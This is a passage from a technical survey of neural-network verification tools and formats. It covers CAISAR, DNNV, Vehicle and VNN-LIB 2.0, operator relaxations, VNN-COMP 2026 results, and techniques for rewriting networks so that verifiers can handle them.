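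CAISAR can send one specification to nine tools, of which six are specialised (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum, AIMOS and SAVer) and three are SMT solvers (cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo). It writes VNN-LIB for α,β-CROWN and nnenum, and translates the network itself into SMT-LIB for the SMT solvers. The user selects a tool with the `--prover` option, without changing the specification.

Alberti and colleagues tested the approach on the ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network. They compared the usual normalised queries with specifications in physical units, for which CAISAR added the normalisation to the network.

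| Verifier | Answers on normalised queries | Answers in physical units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 |
| Marabou's Python version | 8 | 4 |

PyRAT timed out on the other eight properties in physical units, and nnenum crashed on three because of a known bug in its ONNX parser. Marabou doesn't support the `Concat` node that CAISAR needs to reassemble the inputs. CAISAR causes part of the slowdown by processing each input with separate one-dimensional nodes, while verifiers are built for large tensors. A compiler could in principle merge a simple scaling into the first layer instead.

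Marabou's Python version gave four answers for properties in physical units. All four were counterexamples, but nnenum had proved those properties. The Python version also reported a counterexample to the normalised version of property 10, which Marabou itself had proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect a difference in precision, since CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the networks use 32-bit ones. They reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. Sending one specification to several tools made the disagreement easy to find.

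The tests with several networks produced fewer results. On a property about two networks in sequence, Marabou's Python version reported that the property does not hold, while nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour. On a property that two networks differ by at most 0.125, every verifier timed out. Users can state these requirements in CAISAR, but current verifiers have trouble with the networks it generates.

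### DNNP

DNNP, the language of Shriver and colleagues' DNNV framework, stays closer to what machine-learning developers already use, because a DNNP specification is a Python file. The robustness of the small network around (1.0, 0.5) could be written as follows:

```
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
x = np.array([[1.0, 0.5]], dtype=np.float32)
eps = Parameter("epsilon", type=float)

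Forall(z, Implies(x - eps <= z <= x + eps,
                  argmax(N(z)) == argmax(N(x))))
```

The user chooses the network file and the value of `epsilon` on the command line. Python code can load or normalise an image before the property uses it. DNNV then negates the formula, divides it into cases and translates it. Version 0.6.0 added functions such as `min`, `max`, `sum` and `numpy.mean` to the language, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dnnv*.

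Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey argue that DNNV and CAISAR restrict how a specification can transform variables before they enter the network, don't treat quantifiers as ordinary parts of the language, and let a specification apply only one network, and only once. This criticism is too broad, at least for CAISAR, since the ACAS Xu tests include normalisation and CAISAR has been able to combine networks since June 2024.

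### Specifications that a compiler has to reject

If the target format doesn't support "or", a compiler can generate several queries, and if it doesn't support extra variables, the compiler can eliminate them or move the arithmetic into the network. These techniques don't work for properties that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", so Vehicle and CAISAR have to reject them. The alternation can be hard to see in the source. Vehicle's manual page *Verifying a specification* gives an example that contains only `forall`, but a `not` between the two quantifiers turns the inner one into "there exists". Some Vehicle specifications are over 300 lines long, so the compiler uses its type checker to trace where the alternation arises and explain it to the user.

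Products of variables are a less fundamental obstacle. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey's algorithm can handle them if its equation solver can, and VNN-LIB 2.0 allows them in queries. But Vehicle still didn't allow them in July 2026, according to its manual. Vehicle also doesn't check whether the verifier supports the network's layers, so a specification can compile without errors and then fail when the verifier reads the ONNX file.

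### Errors in the compiler

A compiler is another program that the user has to trust. If it generates the wrong query, even a sound verifier will check a different property from the one the user specified. The user can detect a false sat by translating the counterexample back and evaluating the original requirement on it, but a false unsat comes with no counterexample to check, so the user may deploy an unsafe network believing that it has been verified.

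Vehicle 0.2.0 fixed one such error, a bug that wrongly negated certain properties when compiling them for Marabou. The bug affected properties without quantifiers over real-valued variables, so it would not have affected most robustness specifications. A changelog reproduced by Safety CLI records another fix, to the step that rebuilds counterexamples after Fourier–Motzkin elimination.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues have proved in Agda that compilation from Vehicle's core language to verifier queries is sound. This is strong evidence for the design, but the compiler people use is a separate Haskell program. The proof also treats networks as functions on real numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey leave a fully formal proof for VNN-LIB output to future work, because it would have to build on the semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 and a network theory.

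Such a proof does not show that the specification matches the deployed program. If the car's software divides by 10 where `scale` divides by 8, Vehicle's proof will be valid but will not apply to the actual car. Unlike with handwritten queries, a reviewer can find this mistake in one line.

### Which tools generate version 2.0

Daggitt hoped that VNN-LIB 2.0 would make higher-level tools easier to build. Among these tools, Vehicle, which he also works on, has the best-documented support for the standard. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey's paper dates from 2024, but its current text describes compilation to version 2.0 and cites the standard as accessed on 17 December 2025. They report implementing the algorithm in Vehicle. The finished query they print puts comparison signs between the arguments, which the standard's grammar forbids, so it is presumably an illustration rather than the compiler's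 actual output.

Vehicle's July 2026 manual lists two output formats, `MarabouQueries` and `VNNLibQueries`, but gives no version number for the latter. Marabou is still the only verifier that Vehicle can run directly. To use α,β-CROWN, a user has to export the queries, run them separately and combine the answers.

Neither CAISAR nor DNNV is known to generate VNN-LIB 2.0. CAISAR gained its VNN-LIB output in June 2023, long before version 2.0 existed, according to the release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2024). Alberti and colleagues (2025) describe VNN-LIB as covering a single network with linear constraints, which fits version 1.0. CAISAR has since reached release 6.0, which may have added support for version 2.0.

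## Which network architectures verifiers can analyse

A correct query is useless if the verifier can't handle the network. ONNX may not be able to represent the model, the verifier may not be able to read the file, or its bounds may be too loose to prove the property.

ONNX rarely limits which networks a verifier can analyse. It has operators for loops, recurrent layers and rounding, and it can store even a large language model if the weights go in separate files. It can't store a differential equation, though, so the motion of a car that a network steers has to be described outside the file. A verifier that can't read a file usually stops quickly with an error, whereas loose bounds waste more of the user's time because they end in a timeout or an "unknown". The binarised traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition are an extreme case. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples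 for 36 of the 45 instances, so it could clearly process the networks, but no tool proved any property.

### What it takes to support an operator

To read a node, a verifier needs code for the operator as the file's opset defines it, and it has to infer the shape of the result. If it only looks for counterexamples, it then only has to compute the operator. SobolBox works this way, so it treats the network as a black box and makes no assumptions about the architecture, although its sampling method can't handle more than 21,201 inputs. A proof takes more work because the verifier has to enclose every result the operator can produce from a whole set of inputs.

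Linear operators, such as addition, convolution and multiplication by stored weights, are easy to enclose. They turn one zonotope or star set into another without loss, and the verifier only has to apply the operator to the set's centre and each of its directions. nnenum's developers say that it can do this for every linear layer that ONNX Runtime supports. For a nonlinear operator, the developers need a *relaxation*, which is a simpler set that encloses the operator's graph, and a way to split the operator into cases for problems that the relaxation can't settle.

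The small network shows how this works for a ReLU. Take the region around (1.0, 0.5) with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The first hidden sum, $x_0 + x_1$, lies between 0.9 and 2.1, so its ReLU is always active and needs no relaxation. The second sum, $z = x_0 - x_1$, lies between −0.1 and 1.1. Its ReLU can be in either state, which makes the neuron *unstable*. The tightest convex relaxation is a triangle:

$$h_2 \ge 0, \qquad h_2 \ge z, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1.1\,(z + 0.1)}{1.2}.$$

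The third line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−0.1, 0) and (1.1, 1.1). It is furthest from the true value at $z = 0$, where it allows $h_2$ to be 0.092 instead of 0.

The robustness query is sat at this $\epsilon$, with (0.7, 0.8) as a counterexample, so no relaxation could prove that property. Consider instead the claim that class 0 never scores above 2.7. Plain ranges give $y_0 = h_1 + h_2 \le 2.1 + 1.1 = 3.2$, which is inconclusive. With the upper line,

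$$y_0 \le (x_0 + x_1) + \frac{1.1\,(x_0 - x_1 + 0.1)}{1.2},$$

and the right-hand side is largest at $x_0 = 1.3$ and $x_1 = 0.8$, where it is 2.65. This proves the claim.

If the limit were 2.62, the verifier would have to split on the unstable neuron. In the active case, $y_0 = 2x_0$, which is at most 2.6. In the inactive case, $y_0 = x_0 + x_1$, which is at most 2.1. Both maxima are below the limit. A ReLU is linear in each of its states, so neither case needs a relaxation. Splitting therefore makes a verifier complete for linear queries about ReLU networks.

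For the lower side of the triangle, bound propagation usually keeps only one line, $h_2 \ge \alpha z$, and the verifier can soundly choose any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For the margin between the classes, $2h_2 - 0.5$, a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is exact, and a slope of 1 gives −0.7. For other queries, a steeper line gives a better bound. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes along with other parameters.

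### Operators that are harder than ReLU

The sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, has no linear pieces. On the range from −1 to 1, the relaxation of a ReLU is off by up to 0.5, but splitting the range at 0 removes this error completely. The sigmoid stays within about 0.007 of a straight line on the same range, and after a split at 0 the curve in each half still deviates by about 0.007 from the line between its ends. Further splits shrink the gap without closing it, so a verifier may never finish if the true maximum lies exactly on the limit. PyRAT accepts sigmoids, but its developers claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

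Max pooling returns the largest value in a window. It is piecewise linear, like a ReLU, but a window of four values has four cases instead of two. Its relaxation is also loose when the input ranges overlap. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear upper bounds on their maximum are 1 and $a + b$. At $a = b = 0.5$, both bounds equal 1, although the maximum is 0.5.

Attention, the central operation in a transformer, multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by stored weights, a linear operation. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on $ab$ allow any value from −1 to 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 0. Splitting the range of $a$ in half only halves the largest gap between the bounds, and a transformer contains very many of these products.

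Attention also uses Softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If there are two scores, both between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that computes separate ranges for the exponentials, the sum and the division gets 0.07 to 3.69, because it allows the same score to be high in the numerator and low in the denominator. A tool can therefore support every operator in a Softmax written as separate operators and still compute a useless bound. If the tool has a dedicated relaxation for Softmax, a graph with a single `Softmax` node is better.

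Even a dedicated relaxation may be imprecise. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) attribute this to the zonotopes that many tools use, which can't closely represent the set of possible Softmax outputs. Their alternative adds linear constraints and binary variables to a zonotope so it can represent non-convex sets. Computing bounds from such a set normally requires a mixed-integer solver, whose exponential running time makes it impractical for large models. They use Lagrangian duality, an optimisation technique, to avoid this.

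Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With only two values, the larger always becomes 1 and the smaller −1, apart from a slight difference caused by the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Normalising the small network's two inputs this way would make each one jump between −1 and 1 where $x_0 - x_1$ crosses 0. A verifier that bounded the division on its own would get no finite bound, because the divisor can be 0. Longer vectors are less prone to this problem, but it still occurs whenever their values could all be nearly equal. The vision transformers in the competition use batch normalisation instead, which is linear at inference time.

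Binarised networks have this kind of jump in every layer because they use the sign function. A narrow range makes a ReLU's relaxation tight, but the sign function can return −1 or 1 on any range that includes 0, however narrow. Splitting at 0 makes the function constant in each case, so the query is solvable in principle, but thousands of neurons may need a split. The function's slope is also zero everywhere except at 0, so gradient-based attacks get no direction from it.

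Slicing is trivial to analyse when the positions are fixed. ONNX also lets a network compute the positions from its input, so different inputs in a region may produce slices that start in different places or have different lengths. No single linear map then describes the node, and the shapes of all later values may vary too. Agate's 2026 version didn't support any operator whose output shape depends on the input. Networks that select other networks cause similar problems. NN4Sys is a benchmark of networks that replace parts of database and video-streaming software. Its proposers had an index in which the first network's prediction selects the second network, a structure they call inconvenient or unsupported, and they trained one larger network to replace it.

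### What the tools accept

The table lists what developers say about their own tools, mostly in their descriptions for the 2026 competition. The NNV entry also uses the feature list in Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), *NNV3*. Marabou did not take part in 2026, so its entry relies on the operator count by Shriver and colleagues and the tests by Alberti and colleagues.

| Tool | Networks and operators | Limits |
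|---|---|---|
| Bright | Fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU | No other activation functions |
| nnenum | ReLU and the linear layers that ONNX Runtime supports | Only some residual connections |
| Agate | Most common ONNX operators | No output shapes that depend on the input |
| NNV | Feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent, segmentation and graph networks; max and average pooling; ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Feature list has no attention or Softmax |
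| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks; ReLU, sigmoid, Softmax, Floor | Complete only for ReLU-based networks |
| α,β-CROWN | General graphs, including residual, recurrent and transformer networks; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, max and average pooling | None stated |
| Marabou | 12 ONNX operators (2021) | No `Concat` (2025) |

A tool with a long entry in the middle column may still prove little about those networks. NNV's developers entered it in the whole regular track, but it has no listed results for the vision transformers, the traffic signs or VGG-16, a large image classifier. Ladner and colleagues omit a tool from a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance.

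The vision transformers show how far general support currently goes. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the benchmark's proposers removed images that a simple method could verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. Nobody has shown any of ACT's proofs to be wrong, but the proposers also removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to detect.

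Broad coverage used to take a research group years to build, but this may be changing. Vibecheck's developers wrote the tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN were the only tools that solved at least one instance in each of the 30 benchmarks.

### Size and difficulty

The 2026 benchmarks range from networks with a few hundred parameters to VGG-16, which has 138 million. The selection below, ordered by network size, shows how many instances two of the strongest tools solved.

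| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
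| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, and none of LSNC-ReLU, the smallest. The two benchmarks have very different input regions. An LSNC-ReLU property covers a ring of states around the point where a quadrotor should settle, and many neurons can presumably change state within it. A VGG-16 property allows small changes to an image, in anywhere from one pixel to all of them, which may leave most neurons' states unchanged. When every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and its size affects only how long the arithmetic takes. The input region also matters in the small network with two ReLUs, where both are stable at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but only one is at $\epsilon = 0.3$, with the same parameters.

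TLLVerifyBench is a benchmark of randomly generated networks with a special lattice structure. The networks are huge because each one combines several parallel computation paths into a single fully connected network, which fills the weight matrices with zeros but lets more tools read it. They are easier to verify because they have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the two-dimensional input region into small pieces without creating too many.

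Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has unstable neurons where the original had stable ones. The property has the same answer for both networks but is harder to verify on the rewritten one. Difficulty therefore depends on more than the function a network computes.

Training also affects how easily a network can be verified. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained image classifiers to be robust within a given radius and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 2/255, the verifier timed out on 658 properties for the standard network and 1,433 for a wider version. With a radius of 8/255, it timed out on 134 and 132, so widening the network made almost no difference. The networks trained for the larger radius were much easier to verify, even though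 each property covered more inputs. They were also much less accurate, classifying about 57% of test images correctly instead of 84%.

Memory does limit the size of the networks that verifiers can analyse. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard bound propagation has to keep all the weight matrices and the matrices of linear-bound coefficients on a single GPU. The number of coefficients depends on how many values a layer produces, which can be far more than its parameters. VGG-16's first convolution has fewer than 2,000 parameters but produces 3.2 million values. The paper adapts two techniques for training large models to divide the matrices among several GPUs.

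A user whose network is still too large can accept a probabilistic guarantee instead. NNV has a mode based on conformal inference, which runs the network on sampled inputs and computes a region that should contain the output for another random input with a stated probability. It works for any architecture, and the computation it needs grows only with the computation needed to run the network. Tumlin and colleagues use it on networks that mark areas in lung X-rays. However, the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn at random, and an attacker would look for the rare inputs whose outputs fall outside the region.

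### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same layer once for each element of a sequence and passes a hidden state from one step to the next. If the sequence length is fixed, a verifier can unroll the network, treating ten steps as ten layers. NNV can also let the length vary within a finite range. But the bounds the verifier computes tend to get looser with every step, and unrolling doesn't work if the length is unlimited.

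A proof for every length needs a set of states that the layer can't leave. Take a hidden state $h$ that starts at 0 and changes by the rule

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h + x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Unrolling gives a separate upper bound for each sequence length, starting with 1, 1.5 and 1.75. But if $h$ is between 0 and 2, the next state is at most $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$, so it stays in that range. Checking this single step therefore proves the bound of 2 for sequences of any length.

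The verifier has to check that the new set lies inside the old one, which ordinary feed-forward verification never requires. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) found that none of the usual set representations combined efficient propagation, a fast inclusion check and enough precision for both, because their designers assumed a small, fixed number of layers. It proposed a zonotope with an added box as a compromise.

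### Graph networks

A graph network takes as input a set of nodes, the numbers attached to them, and the connections between them. Each layer combines the numbers of neighbouring nodes, then applies an activation function. If the connections are fixed, the combining step is linear, so a verifier can treat it much like an ordinary linear layer. NNV stores the connections alongside a star set, computes the combining step exactly in common architectures, and relaxes the ReLUs. Tumlin and colleagues tested three types of graph network on power flow in IEEE-24, a standard test grid, with uncertain measurements at the nodes. NNV also allows uncertain numbers on the connections, such as the properties of a power line.

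None of the 2026 competition's benchmark descriptions mentions a graph network, so there is little evidence of how well other tools would handle one. A property about adding or removing a connection in the graph would be harder to verify, because the combining step would then change with the input.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation changes a network in two ways, and NNV handles one of them, the rounding of weights. Rounding a weight to 8 bits moves it to the nearest of 256 levels, a change of at most about 0.2% of the weights' range. NNV treats each weight as an unknown number within that distance of its original value, so a proof covers every possible rounding.

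If the input is a single fixed image and only one layer has uncertain weights, the layer's output is linear in those weights, so NNV can compute its possible values exactly. Otherwise, an uncertain weight may multiply an uncertain input, and such products are hard for the verifier to handle, as they are in attention. Tumlin and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers on 100 images, perturbing one layer at a time. With 8-bit rounding in layer fc_4, NNV proved that 69 images kept their class, while an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13. The computation required rises quickly when the perturbed layers are wide or when several layers are perturbed.

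Second, a quantised network computes with integers and rounds its results between layers, which NNV doesn't yet model. Rounding is a step function, so its output jumps from one value to the next, and the sign function in binarised networks is the one-bit version. PyRAT supports Floor, which rounds down, but a tool that can bound the output of one rounding step may still get bounds too loose to be useful after twenty layers of rounding.

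### Controllers in a closed loop

Each of ACAS Xu's properties concerns a single advisory. Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. A separate yearly competition covers such systems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP. The competition doesn't rank its entrants. In 2026 it had twelve benchmarks and four tools: CORA, JuliaReach, immrax and CROWN-Reach (which is related to α,β-CROWN).

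The networks are tiny by VNN-COMP's standards. In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tool has to prove that the distance stays safe for the next 5 seconds. This takes 50 rounds, each of which bounds the network's output and then the motion of both cars until the next decision. Each round's overestimate carries over into the starting set for the next. If each round made the set 5% wider, it would be more than 11 times as wide at the end.

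Separate bounds for the network and the cars would be even looser. The controller brakes harder when the gap is small, but independent ranges would include the case where it brakes gently at the smallest gap. CROWN-Reach therefore bounds the network's output by linear functions of the state, and combines these bounds with Taylor models of the cars' motion, which are polynomials with an interval for the error. Tools also differ in the systems they analyse. A real controller decides periodically and holds each decision until the next, but immrax can only analyse a network that responds continuously.

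VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, adds discrete choices because the previous advisory determines which of its nine networks computes the next advisory. If part of the current set of states leads to "do not climb" and another part to "do not descend", the tool has to follow each part through a different network, and repeat this every second.

A VNN-LIB query can't include a differential equation, but it can express a one-step version of the question. As with the recurrent layer, the idea is to find a set of safe states and prove that no single step leaves it. The cersyve benchmark puts the system's dynamics, the controller and the description of the safe set into one ONNX file, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 of its instances. LSNC-ReLU also includes the dynamics in its file, as a small ReLU network trained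 to imitate a quadrotor. A proof about that file applies to a real quadrotor only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

### Language models

A language model combines almost everything above: attention, Softmax, layer normalisation, large size, and a loop that feeds each word back into the network. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both list transformers among the networks they support, so at least one of them should be able to read a small exported language model. Specifying a useful region of inputs is harder. The model turns each word or part of a word (a *token*) into a vector, so the possible inputs are separate points. If each of ten words has four synonyms, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, versions of the sentence. A box around the vectors covers all of these versions in one query, but it also contains points that match no text, and a counterexample could be one of those points.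 Inserting a word shifts everything after it, so no small box covers that change.

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) starts from synonym substitution to develop formal certificates of fairness. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, an existing model converts sentences to vectors, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The verifier examines only a classifier with one hidden layer, not a language model. The classifier decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each box contains the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, but the network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the conversion from text to numbers.

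Work on language models remains small in scale. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA to them. CORA encloses a nonlinear layer using a linear approximation and an interval for the error. NeuralSAT's developers are working on ZonoGPT, a set representation for large GPT models, which Ladner and colleagues list among the tool's references.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, about the size of VGG-16. It tests whether the most likely next token stays the same when the model's internal representation of the text changes slightly. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, and computing how all their scores respond was intractable, so the method concentrates on a limited number of them. With a perturbation of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not full proofs. The method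 multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and with a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but some of the certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the errors found in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, though no theorem guarantees that it always will.

Even a sound proof of this kind would cover only one token. For an answer of 100 tokens, the user would need a separate query for each token, with the text generated so far as part of the input. If different inputs in the region could produce different next tokens, the later queries would also have to cover every possible continuation. In each query, VNN-LIB can require one token to score higher than another, but there is no known way to write "gives no harmful medical advice" as a set of such comparisons.

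## Rewriting a network to fit the formats and the tools

When a verifier rejects a network, the user can try another verifier or change the network. Some changes preserve the network's output for every input, at least in exact arithmetic. Others require training a different model, and a proof about that model doesn't carry over to the original. People also add nodes when the query language can't express the property they care about. The new file still contains the original network, but the file's outputs have a different meaning.

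### Removing and merging linear steps

Batch normalisation is the easiest layer to remove. At inference time it subtracts a stored mean $\mu$ from a value, divides by a stored standard deviation $s$, multiplies by a trained scale $\gamma$ and adds a trained shift $\beta$. If the value comes from a linear layer as $w \cdot x + c$, the result is

$$\gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x + c - \mu}{s} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{s}\,w \cdot x + \left(\frac{\gamma\,(c - \mu)}{s} + \beta\right),$$

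which is a linear layer with new weights and a new bias. Suppose the small network normalised its first hidden sum with $\mu = 0.5$, $s = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The sum $x_0 + x_1$ would become $0.5x_0 + 0.5x_1 - 0.25$, and the normalisation node could go.

DNNV folds batch normalisation into the convolution or `Gemm` before it. If there is none, it turns the normalisation into a separate convolution. According to Shriver and colleagues, verifiers that had no explicit support for batch normalisation, such as Neurify and Marabou, could analyse these networks after the change.

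Merging the new convolution into the *next* one is riskier, because many convolutions surround the image with zeros. Suppose the normalisation adds 1 to every value in the image. The next layer still pads the result with zeros, but a merged layer would in effect add 1 to the border too, and would compute wrong values near the edges. DNNV therefore merges two convolutions only in special cases, and never if either uses zero padding.

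DNNV has five other simplifications. It deletes nodes that do nothing, such as a `Concat` with a single input, and moves an explicit `Pad` into the convolution or pooling step that follows. It turns a `MatMul` followed by an `Add` into a `Gemm`, as with the third and fourth nodes of the small network, and multiplies consecutive `Gemm` nodes together. When an activation function follows a reshaping node, DNNV swaps the two. The swap doesn't change the computed values, but a `Flatten` between a layer and its ReLU could hide the pattern Neurify expects, which is convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, all with ReLU activations.

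Shriver and colleagues tested DNNV in 2021 on 19 benchmarks that developers had used to evaluate 13 verifiers. Planet, a verifier from 2017, could run 5 of the benchmarks without DNNV and 16 with it. nnenum went from 1 to 13. In total, DNNV raised the number of working pairs of verifier and benchmark from 68 to 166. Activation functions ruled out 24 of the remaining pairs, and the other 57 seemed possible but still didn't work. For example, nnenum couldn't run benchmarks with residual connections because DNNV had no way to remove them.

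A pair "worked" if the verifier could run on the benchmark, whether or not it solved anything. The totals include cases where translating the file format may have been enough, so they overstate the effect of rewriting the graph. They are also out of date, since nnenum is the only one of the 13 verifiers that entered the 2026 competition.

CoCoNet, a graphical tool by Demarchi and colleagues, converts a network without simplifying it. Its `-convert` option turns a PyTorch model into an ONNX file, and its `-check` option tests whether an ONNX file complies with VNN-LIB 1.0. Conversion works only for operators on the VNN-LIB list, so a user whose model has any other layer has to change the model first. In 2023 the list had 21 operators and covered only sequential networks, in which each layer feeds the next. Demarchi and colleagues planned to add residual and recurrent networks. A user can also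 build a network in CoCoNet, export it to PyTorch for training, and load it again afterwards. Avoiding unsupported layers this way is easier than removing them from a trained model.

### Max pooling as a set of ReLUs

The original Reluplex couldn't handle max pooling, so users had to express it with ReLUs. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) first breaks the maximum of a window into maxima of pairs, and then writes each pair as

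$$\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - l) + l,$$

where $l$ is a lower bound on $b$. The first ReLU gives the amount by which $a$ exceeds $b$. The other two terms only carry $b$ past the activation function. Since $b - l$ is never negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and adding $l$ restores $b$. The same trick could carry a residual connection through a layer of ReLUs.

The formula is correct only where $l$ is a lower bound. With $l = 0$, $a = -2$ and $b = -1$, it gives 0 instead of −1. If $l$ was computed for the input region of one property, the rewritten file may be wrong for a property with a larger region. If the pooled values come from ReLUs, $l = 0$ is always valid.

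Rewriting max pooling as ReLUs takes three pairwise comparisons, and therefore six ReLUs, for a window of four values. The first pooling layer of VGG-16 has about 800,000 such windows, so the rewriting would add 4.8 million ReLUs. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced Planet, objects to the method for this reason. Planet handles max pooling directly, by splitting the problem according to which value in the window is largest. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) also gives a mixed-integer encoding, with one 0/1 variable for each value in the window.

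Half of the added ReLUs are always active and never need a split. The others are unstable whenever either value of the pair could be the larger one, and their relaxation loosens the bounds. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, relaxing $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ gives

$$\max(a, b) \le b + \frac{a - b + 1}{2} = \frac{a + b + 1}{2}.$$

The direct relaxation of max pooling has two upper bounds, 1 and $a + b$. The new bound is their average, so it is never better than the smaller of the two. At $a = b = 1$, it allows the maximum to be 1.5. So even after an exact rewriting, a verifier can return "unknown" for a property it could have proved on the original network.

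Verifiers that support max pooling directly aren't necessarily fast. According to *CAPM* (2024), DeepPoly took 3 days to verify 100 images on a benchmark with max pooling, and PRIMA took 6.5 days. The paper's own method still breaks max pooling into ReLUs.

DNNV couldn't support the Collision Detection benchmark, which has 500 robustness properties for a small network that predicts whether two simulated vehicles will collide. The network applies max pooling to a flat tensor, which Shriver and colleagues couldn't encode in ONNX. Other researchers had already replaced the pooling with fully connected ReLU layers and saved the result as a .nnet file, which Marabou could read.

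### Parallel paths in one matrix

A two-level lattice network divides a set of linear functions into groups, takes the minimum of each group, and returns the largest of these minima. The natural way to draw it has a separate computation path for each group. James Ferlez, who proposed TLLVerifyBench, stacked these paths so that more tools could read the files. If one path multiplies its values by a matrix $A$ and another by $B$, the stacked layer uses

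$$\begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & B \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros prevent the paths from affecting each other, so the function stays the same. With 64 paths of equal size, 63 of every 64 entries are zero, and a tool that stores the full matrix has to store these zeros too. Stacking also hides the lattice structure that specialised algorithms use to verify these networks quickly. Ferlez proposed the benchmark to compare such algorithms with general verifiers.

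### Moving part of the property into the network

Some verifiers accept only one type of property. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only local robustness properties, so it can't check a rule such as "if the network classifies an image as a coat, the pullover score is at least as high as the sneaker score". DNNV works around this limit by adding layers to the network that test for a violation.

For the small network, the violation $y_1 \ge y_0$ means $y_0 - y_1 \le 0$. The added layers compute $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_0 - y_1)$ and a second output that is always 0. For the input (1.0, 0.5), $s$ is 0.5. For (0.8, 0.7), which violates the property, $s$ is 0. The original property therefore holds if the first output is always higher than the second, which is a robustness property. If a violation consists of several inequalities that must all be true, DNNV uses one ReLU for each and adds them up, so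 the sum is 0 only when every inequality is true. If the violation has alternatives joined by "or", DNNV creates a separate network for each. Agate, the 2026 tool by DNNV's first author, puts all the alternatives into a single model.

DNNV's method needs non-strict inequalities, so it replaces $y < b$ with $y \le b'$, where $b'$ is the largest representable number below $b$. This is exact for floating-point outputs. But many verifiers reason over real numbers, where the replacement misses any violation with $y$ strictly between $b'$ and $b$.

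Benchmark proposers have added nodes by hand for similar reasons. Ladner and colleagues reproduce their explanations. LinearizeNN contains a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that account for changes in the surroundings. The property requires the controller to stay close to a linear model:

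$$Ax + b + L \le f(x) \le Ax + b + U.$$

The limits on the output depend on the input, and the proposers thought VNN-LIB could not express such limits. They added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines them with the output. The modified network can then output $f(x) - Ax$, which needs only constant limits.

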